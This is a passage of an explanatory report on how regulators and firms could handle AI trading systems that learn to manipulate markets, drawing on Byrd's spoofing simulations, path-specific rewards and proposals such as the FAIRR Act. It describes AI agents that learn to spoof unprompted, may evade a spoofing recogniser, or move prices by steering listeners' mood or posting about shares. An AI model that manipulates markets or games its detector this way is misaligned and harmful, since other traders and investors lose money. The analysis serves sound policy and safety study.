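### What regulators run in late 2026

The largest market surveillance system in the United States is the Consolidated Audit Trail, which follows every order for listed shares and share options from origin to execution or cancellation. It took in 154 trillion events in 2024, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). Investigators use it to look for practices such as spoofing, which leave a trace in the orders.

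The audit trail would be of limited use against the hypothetical fund. It does not cover index futures, so the fund's own trades would be missing. It would include the trades of listeners who sold shares, and in theory a regulator could compare those trades with what each person had heard. But the SEC removed customers' names from the system in January 2026. Investigators can still use an anonymous identifier to follow one customer's trades across several brokers, but they must ask the brokers who the customer is.

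Many people would consider that a good thing, since a government database linking people's music to their trades would seriously invade their privacy. The American Securities Association, an industry group, already calls the audit trail "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (quoted in Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*).

On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the audit trail from the exchanges and other industry bodies that run it, while collecting substantially the same data. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that firms would have to keep most of their clocks accurate to within 50 milliseconds, and that the public can comment until January 25, 2027. Accurate clocks make it easier to tell whether a trade came before or after a post, but the proposal would not add any record of posts or songs.

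The CFTC collects daily reports on large traders' futures positions, which would probably include a $1 billion position. The agency had 543 full-time employees in spring 2026, down from 708 at the end of fiscal 2024, according to the futures industry group FIA. Its chairman, Michael Selig, told Congress in April that AI and other new surveillance tools were helping to make up for the cuts. FedScoop's *AI helping downsized CFTC run smoother than ever, chairman claims* notes that the agency's published inventory listed only three uses of AI. FedScoop also reported that an earlier pilot used machine learning to find spoofing in the agency's data. Such a tool would not detect a system that plays sad songs and places ordinary orders.

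The CFTC and the SEC signed an agreement in March 2026 that experts expect will speed up data sharing between the two agencies. That could help in Case C, where the fund trades futures and its listeners trade shares, though neither agency's trading data includes the songs.

Paperjam's *L'IA bouscule à son tour les régulateurs financiers européens* reports that the executive director of the European Securities and Markets Authority discussed her plans for AI in supervision, and the obstacles to them, at an event in Paris. Davis (2026), in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision*, reported on December 4 that agencies are using AI to monitor both financial exposures and communication. A regulator that monitors both has some of the data needed to compare them, but it would still have to match each firm's exposures to its communication day by day.

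Investigators already compare posts with trades by hand once they have a suspect. The prosecution of Andrew Left relied on comparing the times of his posts and trades. Regulators also watch social media for organised schemes. In 2021 Australia's securities regulator posted a warning in a Telegram group where people were planning pump and dumps, saying it could see all trades and find out who made them.

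These methods work for Case A and could work for Case B, because anyone can read and copy public posts. The songs in Case C are harder to collect, since an app can play something different to every user. Only the app's owner can know what each person heard on a particular morning, and the owner may not have kept a record unless the law requires one.

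## What duties could be placed on the firm that runs the system?

Lawmakers could require a firm to test its system, log what the system publishes, and keep trading profit out of the reward the system gets for its content. A regulator could then act on a missing test or log without proving that anyone meant to move a price, or that the price moved. Today's duties mostly cover the orders a system places, not what it publishes, so they would do little about the sad songs in Case C.

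### Duties that already exist

On August 1, 2012, faulty software at the brokerage Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million. The SEC fined Knight $12 million under the Market Access Rule for lacking adequate controls, without accusing it of manipulation.

That rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders automatically before sending them, including orders from customers, and to block any that exceed preset credit limits or look like mistakes. The rule covers securities but not index futures. In 2015 the CFTC proposed detailed rules for algorithmic trading in futures, but it dropped them in 2020 and left most of the details to the exchanges. Such checks would not stop the fund in Case C, because its orders are ordinary.

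Supervisory duties are broader. FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, requires each broker to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to keep the broker within the law. Its 2015 guidance on algorithms recommends reviewing code, testing it before use and monitoring it afterwards. People who design share-trading algorithms at these firms must register and pass an exam. FINRA's 2026 oversight report also lists badly designed reward functions among the risks of AI agents, and the hypothetical fund has a similar problem.

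The CFTC requires the firms it registers to supervise their futures business diligently, and it can penalise poor supervision without proving any other violation. The agency could argue that an app connected to the fund's trading system is part of that business, but the fund would answer that playing music is not futures trading.

Separate FINRA rules require brokers' public communications to be fair and balanced, and bar brokers from trading on advance knowledge of their own research reports. The second rule would stop much of Case B if the fund were a broker, but hedge funds and music apps are not brokers.

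Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms, requires firms that use trading algorithms to have effective controls over them. Under a related technical standard, firms must test an algorithm before using it, check that it doesn't behave in unintended ways, keep a way to cancel all its orders at once, and monitor their trading for signs of manipulation. High-frequency traders must also keep detailed records of their orders for five years.

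The required tests could miss Case C, even though a system that has learned to match songs to its position is behaving in an unintended way. EU law defines algorithmic trading by how software handles orders, so a firm could test only that part. Article 17 also requires controls to prevent the use of a trading system for market abuse. Those controls help in Case A, where the posts are abusive, but may not help in Case C, where the songs are probably not abusive.

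Firms must repeat the tests before a substantial update, but a system that keeps learning changes a little every day. Each day's change may be too small to count as substantial, even if the system behaves quite differently after a year.

| Duty | Does it cover publishing? | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Market Access Rule | No | Firms that trade only futures |
| FINRA rules on supervision and algorithms | Yes, through separate rules on communications and research | Funds, app owners and retail users |
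| CFTC duty to supervise | Perhaps, if the content is part of the firm's futures business | Unregistered traders, including some fund managers |
| MiFID II Article 17 and its technical standard | Only where the content would itself be market abuse | Retail users, and many funds that trade through a broker |

### Agents in retail accounts

Individuals can now run trading agents too. In 2026 the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect an outside AI agent to a dedicated account. LexBlog explains that the agent can see positions and order history across all the customer's Robinhood accounts, but can trade only with money in the dedicated one. Customers can approve each trade or let the agent act alone. Robinhood's terms make customers responsible for whatever the agent does.

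These customers are not brokers or registered firms, so they have no duty to test the agent or keep records of its behaviour. Robinhood must still check the orders. But if the customer has also connected the agent to a social media account, Robinhood may never see the posts.

Restricting the agent to one account limits its losses, but not what it might try to achieve. Suppose a customer holds $50,000 of a small company's shares in their main account and tells the agent, which has $2,000, to maximise their total wealth. The agent could try to push up the share price by posting cheerfully about the company or, as in the benchmark experiments, by buying shares at a loss. One such agent could hardly affect the S&P 500, but thousands of agents built on the same model might make similar choices.

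It is unclear who else would be responsible. LexBlog says US law has not settled whether the agent's developer or the platform counts as an investment adviser or a broker. Contract terms can divide losses between Robinhood and its customers, but they do not determine what regulators can demand of either.

In a Bank of England staff blog post, *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, Denton (2025) argues that financial infrastructure could provide "chokepoints" for monitoring and controlling AI agents. An agent needs an account to trade, so a broker could refuse access until the customer says whether the agent can also publish. This would cost little, but a customer could lie or give the agent a social media account later.

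### The FAIRR Act

The most direct attempt to remove the need for intent was the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, or FAIRR Act, the US Senate bill that Ayres and Balkin cite. Senator Mark Warner introduced it in December 2023, partly in response to the benchmark experiments, according to Rauterberg. The bill would also have required a council of US financial regulators to study the risks of AI and report any gaps in their powers.

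Its liability clause would have made people who deploy an AI system responsible for its violations of the securities laws, even without proof of scienter. They would avoid liability only if they "took reasonable steps to prevent such acts, practices, conduct and outcome". Rauterberg says this amounts to a negligence standard, or to strict liability with a defence of reasonable caution. On the second reading, the firm would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

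The quoted words leave "reasonable steps" open. American courts often judge care by comparing the cost of a precaution, B, with the harm it would prevent. A firm is careless if it skips a precaution when

B < P × L

where P is the probability of harm without the precaution and L is the size of the loss. Suppose in Case A that there is a 1% chance each year that the system posts a false claim about a bank, and that investors who sell before the correction would lose $40 million. The expected loss is $400,000 a year. If checking every claim about a named company would prevent that loss for less than $400,000, a reasonable fund would do it. It should also stop posting when somebody reports an error.

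In Case B, reasonable steps would include disclosing the fund's position and checking whether a selection of accurate facts gives a misleading picture.

In Case C, P is hard to estimate because the evidence that songs move the index is so weak. But the fund could stop counting trading profit when it chooses songs, at no cost to the legitimate business. In the earlier example, the neutral playlist earned more from listeners, and the system chose the cheerful one only because it also raised the index. With trading profit excluded, the app would earn $1,000 a day more, and the fund would lose only the money it made by moving the index. It would also cost little to keep a log of songs and positions, and to test whether the songs change when only the position does.

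The clause would still not make the fund liable in Case C. It removes the need to prove a state of mind, but it requires a violation, and sad songs probably don't violate the securities laws. The best available charge was under the futures statute's ban on price manipulation, but the clause covers only securities law.

Removing scienter could also make other provisions too broad. Without its purpose requirement, section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act would cover almost any large order. A pension fund would then depend on the reasonable-steps defence, although no reasonable step can stop a large purchase from affecting the price. A court might avoid this by deciding that "scienter" does not include purpose, but a new bill should say so.

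The FAIRR Act lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and nobody appears to have reintroduced it by late 2026.

### Teaching a system not to spoof

Firms could also train a system to avoid manipulation. Byrd (2022) tested this in *Learning Not to Spoof*, using a simulated share market with 1,000 slower traders and ten fast ones that predict prices from displayed orders. This makes the fast traders especially vulnerable to spoofing, which uses false orders to mislead other traders.

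Byrd first wrote a program that spoofed on purpose. It bought shares, placed large bids just below the best price, waited for others to bid the price up, then sold its shares and cancelled the bids. Byrd then used the program's activity to train a recogniser, a neural network that takes a trader's last 20 actions and gives them a score Θ between 0 (honest) and 1 (spoofing). In a test on about 522,000 sequences, about 17,000 of them spoofing, the recogniser raised 36 false alarms and missed one case.

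The next experiment used a Q-learning agent rewarded for its profit, minus a small charge for each request it sent to the exchange. The agent could buy, sell, place bids below the market price and cancel them. It was not instructed to spoof, but after ten simulated days of training it had learned to. A version that could not cancel orders, and so could not spoof, still made a modest profit.

Byrd then used the recogniser to guide the agent in two ways. The first, reward shaping, reduces the reward r for a profitable sale when the recent actions look like spoofing:

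r′ = r × (1 − Θ)

A profit of $1,000 with a score of 0.9 therefore earns a reward of only $100. Before the agent acts, the second method, action reranking, scores the sequence that each possible action would create and multiplies the agent's estimate Q for that action by 1 − Θ. This makes the agent less likely to choose an action that looks profitable but would complete a spoof.

The table shows the average results per day.

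| Agent | Profit | Spoofing score | Average result for each of nine fast traders |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Honest program | $517 | 0.000 | −$1,654 |
| Learner that could not cancel | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| Spoofing program | $48,627 | 0.842 | −$158,853 |
| Learner without guidance | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
| Learner with reward shaping | $19,987 | 0.072 | −$86,130 |
| Learner with action reranking | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |

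The guided agents earned about two-thirds less than the unguided agent, and their spoofing scores were more than 90% lower. They also avoided the unguided agent's rare but catastrophic losses, which Byrd thinks came from false bids that other traders accepted before the agent could cancel them. Byrd concludes that the guided agents remained profitable without learning to spoof.

The last column casts doubt on that conclusion. With an honest agent in the market, the nine fast traders together lost about $15,000 a day. With a guided agent they lost more than $750,000, and most of that went to the slower traders. The guided agents also earned about 40 times as much as the honest agent. They may have found a legal strategy, such as placing large bids they were willing to have filled. But they may also have kept spoofing occasionally, or learned a variation the recogniser missed. Byrd measured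 spoofing by the recogniser's score, so the experiment can't rule out either possibility.

The recogniser might also do much worse in a real market, where high-frequency traders cancel most of their orders for ordinary reasons. In the simulation, it was nearly as accurate when its input showed only whether each action placed or cancelled an order, which suggests that the simulated honest traders rarely cancelled in the same pattern as the manipulative ones.

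Byrd acknowledges that guidance can prevent only what the recogniser detects, and recommends using several recognisers together. Byrd also suggests that regulators could require firms to do this as a good-faith effort. That would give "reasonable steps" a more definite meaning, though a firm could comply using weak recognisers.

For Case C, a firm would first need examples of manipulation through mood. It could generate them with a program that deliberately matches songs to positions, then train a recogniser on both records. The system might respond by playing sad songs the day before it goes short instead of the same day, so the firm would have to keep looking for new variations.

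### Removing the reward for changing mood

A firm can avoid that contest by changing what the system is rewarded for. In 2022 Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed path-specific objectives, which reward an agent for some effects of its actions and ignore others. The designer draws a diagram of how actions lead to reward, marks the routes that the agent should not exploit, and calculates the reward as if the agent's actions had no effect through those routes.

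The fund wants its app to earn money by pleasing listeners, and has no legitimate need for it to earn money by moving the index. It could therefore score each playlist a with

reward = listener income from a + trading profit if the app had played its default songs

The second term is the same whichever playlist the system chooses, so it can't affect the choice. If the default songs are the neutral playlist, which has no effect on the index, the cheerful playlist in the earlier example scores $10,000 and the neutral one $11,000, which is only what each earns from listeners. If listeners liked the cheerful songs enough to pay $12,000, the system would play them, and any effect on the index would be a side effect.

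The fund should design the system's reward to leave out the effect of listeners' mood on prices, but not every effect of mood. Cheerful listeners may also stay in the app longer, which is a legitimate reason to cheer them up.

In Case C, the fund can reward the song-picking software for listener income alone and reward separate software for trading profit. This doesn't require measuring what the index would have done under the default songs, which could take decades.

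Case B is harder. An activist short seller makes money when a report about fraud lowers a share price, and investors should have the information in that report. But gloomy wording may lower the price further through mood. To reward only the effect of the facts, the fund would have to estimate how much of each fall came from the facts and how much from the tone, which nobody can do reliably for a single article.

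Separate rewards also leave two loopholes. The trading software can still use information about what the app will play to place trades, even though it no longer influences the choice. Managers can also restore the old incentive without changing the code. If they run 20 versions of the playlist software and keep whichever was running when the fund did best, they are selecting songs for trading profit themselves.

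### Separating trading from publishing

A structural rule would stop the fund's trading and playlist operations from sharing information. The trading software would not have access to the playlist in advance, the playlist software would not have access to the fund's position, and nobody could use trading results to judge the playlist software. Banks already separate their research analysts from their trading desks in a similar way. Executives who oversee both operations could still coordinate them, so the rule would need to cover people as well as software.

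A stricter rule would forbid anyone from owning both businesses. It would end companies like Hunterbrook, which pays for investigative reporting by trading on it, and the public might lose some reports of real fraud. It would also be easy to evade, because a fund could pay an independent app to play certain songs.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty from a recogniser | Lost profit, about two-thirds in Byrd's simulation | Any scheme that the recogniser has not learned |
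| Separate rewards | Profit from moving prices with content | Bets on content the fund knows is coming, and managers who select for trading profit |
| Information barrier | The above, plus staff and systems to maintain the barrier | Executives who see both sides |
| Ban on owning both | Businesses that fund research by trading on it | Payments to outside publishers |

Separate rewards and an information barrier seem the best combination for Case C, because an honest app loses almost nothing. They would suit Case B less well, since an activist short seller needs to connect research with trading, so a duty to disclose the position is better there.

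### What regulators did in 2025 and 2026

The SEC proposed a rule in July 2023 that might have covered one version of Case C. It would have required brokers and investment advisers to identify technology that guided investors' behaviour in ways that put the firm's interests first, and then to eliminate or neutralise the effect rather than just disclose the conflict.

The proposed rule could plausibly have applied if the fund's songs played inside a brokerage app, where the system could learn their effect on customers fastest. It would not have covered a music app whose listeners were not the firm's customers. Critics complained that the rule's definition of the technology was broad enough to include spreadsheets. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others, and said any future rule would begin with a new proposal.

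The CFTC has relied on existing rules. In a December 2024 letter, its staff reminded firms that current requirements apply when they use AI. According to LexBlog, its staff did not explain in the letter how intent-based offences apply to an autonomous system. Neither agency appears to have proposed a rule on learned manipulation since then.

The Bank of England has paid more attention to the problem, mainly as a threat to financial stability. In its April 2025 report, the Bank raised the possibility that models could learn to profit from stress, and warned that they could collude or manipulate markets without their managers intending it or knowing. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time. According to Hall, the Bank would usually raise any concern with the firms first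 and then with regulators (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Insurance Journal reports that the Bank rejected this in its letter of April 2026 and pointed to its simulations and its work with other countries on trading agents.

In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank, said in June that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of an agent lead to herding. Breeden said this work could also examine whether agents' objectives should include public policy goals, and whether markets need a switch that stops trading when faulty models cause a crash.

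Of the Bank's ideas, a rule about agents' objectives is the most relevant to Case C because it could cover path-specific rewards. A market-wide switch would not help, because a fall of five basis points would be too small to trigger it. Breeden doubted that a person could approve everything an agent does. A human reviewer would be of limited use in Case C anyway, since each song looks harmless and only the pattern over many days is suspicious.

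Jonathan Hall returned to the subject on November 11, 2026, in a talk listed as "Principals and Agents" in the Bank of England's *Speeches* feed. He warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). Later that month, the committee examined what might happen when many agents respond to similar information, Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports. Both concern many systems acting together, but the hypothetical fund has only one.

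British regulators can already punish senior managers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. In a 2024 speech, Hall warned that heads of trading would answer for their algorithms, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. But as with the FAIRR Act, the firm must first have broken a rule.

### Would new duties do more good than harm?

Rauterberg, who studied learned manipulation with Michael Barr, Megan Shearer and Michael Wellman, favours a supervisory approach. Regulators would rely less on severe punishment after the fact and more on rules that shape behaviour in advance, with lighter penalties that do not depend on malice. Rauterberg argues that AI will act too quickly and too widely for regulators to deal with each case separately.

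This approach suits Case C because a supervisor can act without proving manipulation. But Rauterberg also expects supervision to be far simpler for trading than for online content, since exchanges and brokers already act as gatekeepers for trades. In Case C the trades are ordinary and the content is the problem, so a supervisor would need access to the content side of the system, which has no gatekeeper.

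Gina-Gail Fletcher argued in 2021 that manipulation law fails to deter algorithmic manipulation because punishment that depends on proving scienter is too uncertain. Suppose, for example, that a fund makes $25 million a year from its songs and has a 10% chance of a $100 million fine. The expected fine is $10 million, so the scheme is still profitable. The fine would have to exceed $250 million to eliminate the expected profit.

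Light penalties have the same weakness, even when they are nearly certain to be imposed. A $1 million fine for failing to keep a log would not deter this fund. A supervisor would also need the power to take back the profit, or to suspend the system until the firm complied.

Joseph Hall, a securities lawyer at Davis Polk, wants Congress to act, and draws lessons from the history of cryptocurrency regulation in an article that Davis Polk summarises. LexBlog makes the same comparison, noting that crypto led to years of litigation because it did not fit existing legal categories. A statute could settle who is responsible for an agent before courts reach conflicting answers. But it could also lock in a poor definition while the technology is still changing.

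The case for relying on existing law is that most of its duties apply to any technology. A firm cannot escape its duty to supervise by saying software made the decision, and false posts are unlawful when managers are reckless about them. This argument is reasonable for Case A, but for Case C it depends on a regulator being willing to stretch rules about orders to cover songs.

Choudhuri, in *Securities Regulation and Artificial Intelligence*, warns that blanket liability for conduct nobody could foresee would discourage innovation. Choudhuri proposes a sliding scale instead, with liability depending on the system's purpose, its autonomy, how closely people supervise it, and how predictable the harm was. Firms would also undergo periodic audits and could test new strategies under a regulator's supervision. A sliding scale is fairer than a single rule, but firms might struggle to predict where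 a court would place them.

Lawmakers could limit the chilling effect by applying the new duties only to firms that hold large trading positions and also control content with a large audience, such as one of the biggest social networks or a brokerage app with a million users. Those firms would keep trading profit out of the reward for the system that selects content, record what each user saw, and let a supervisor compare the records with the firm's trading positions. The records would need strong privacy protection. Most trading firms publish nothing to the public, so they would have no new duties.
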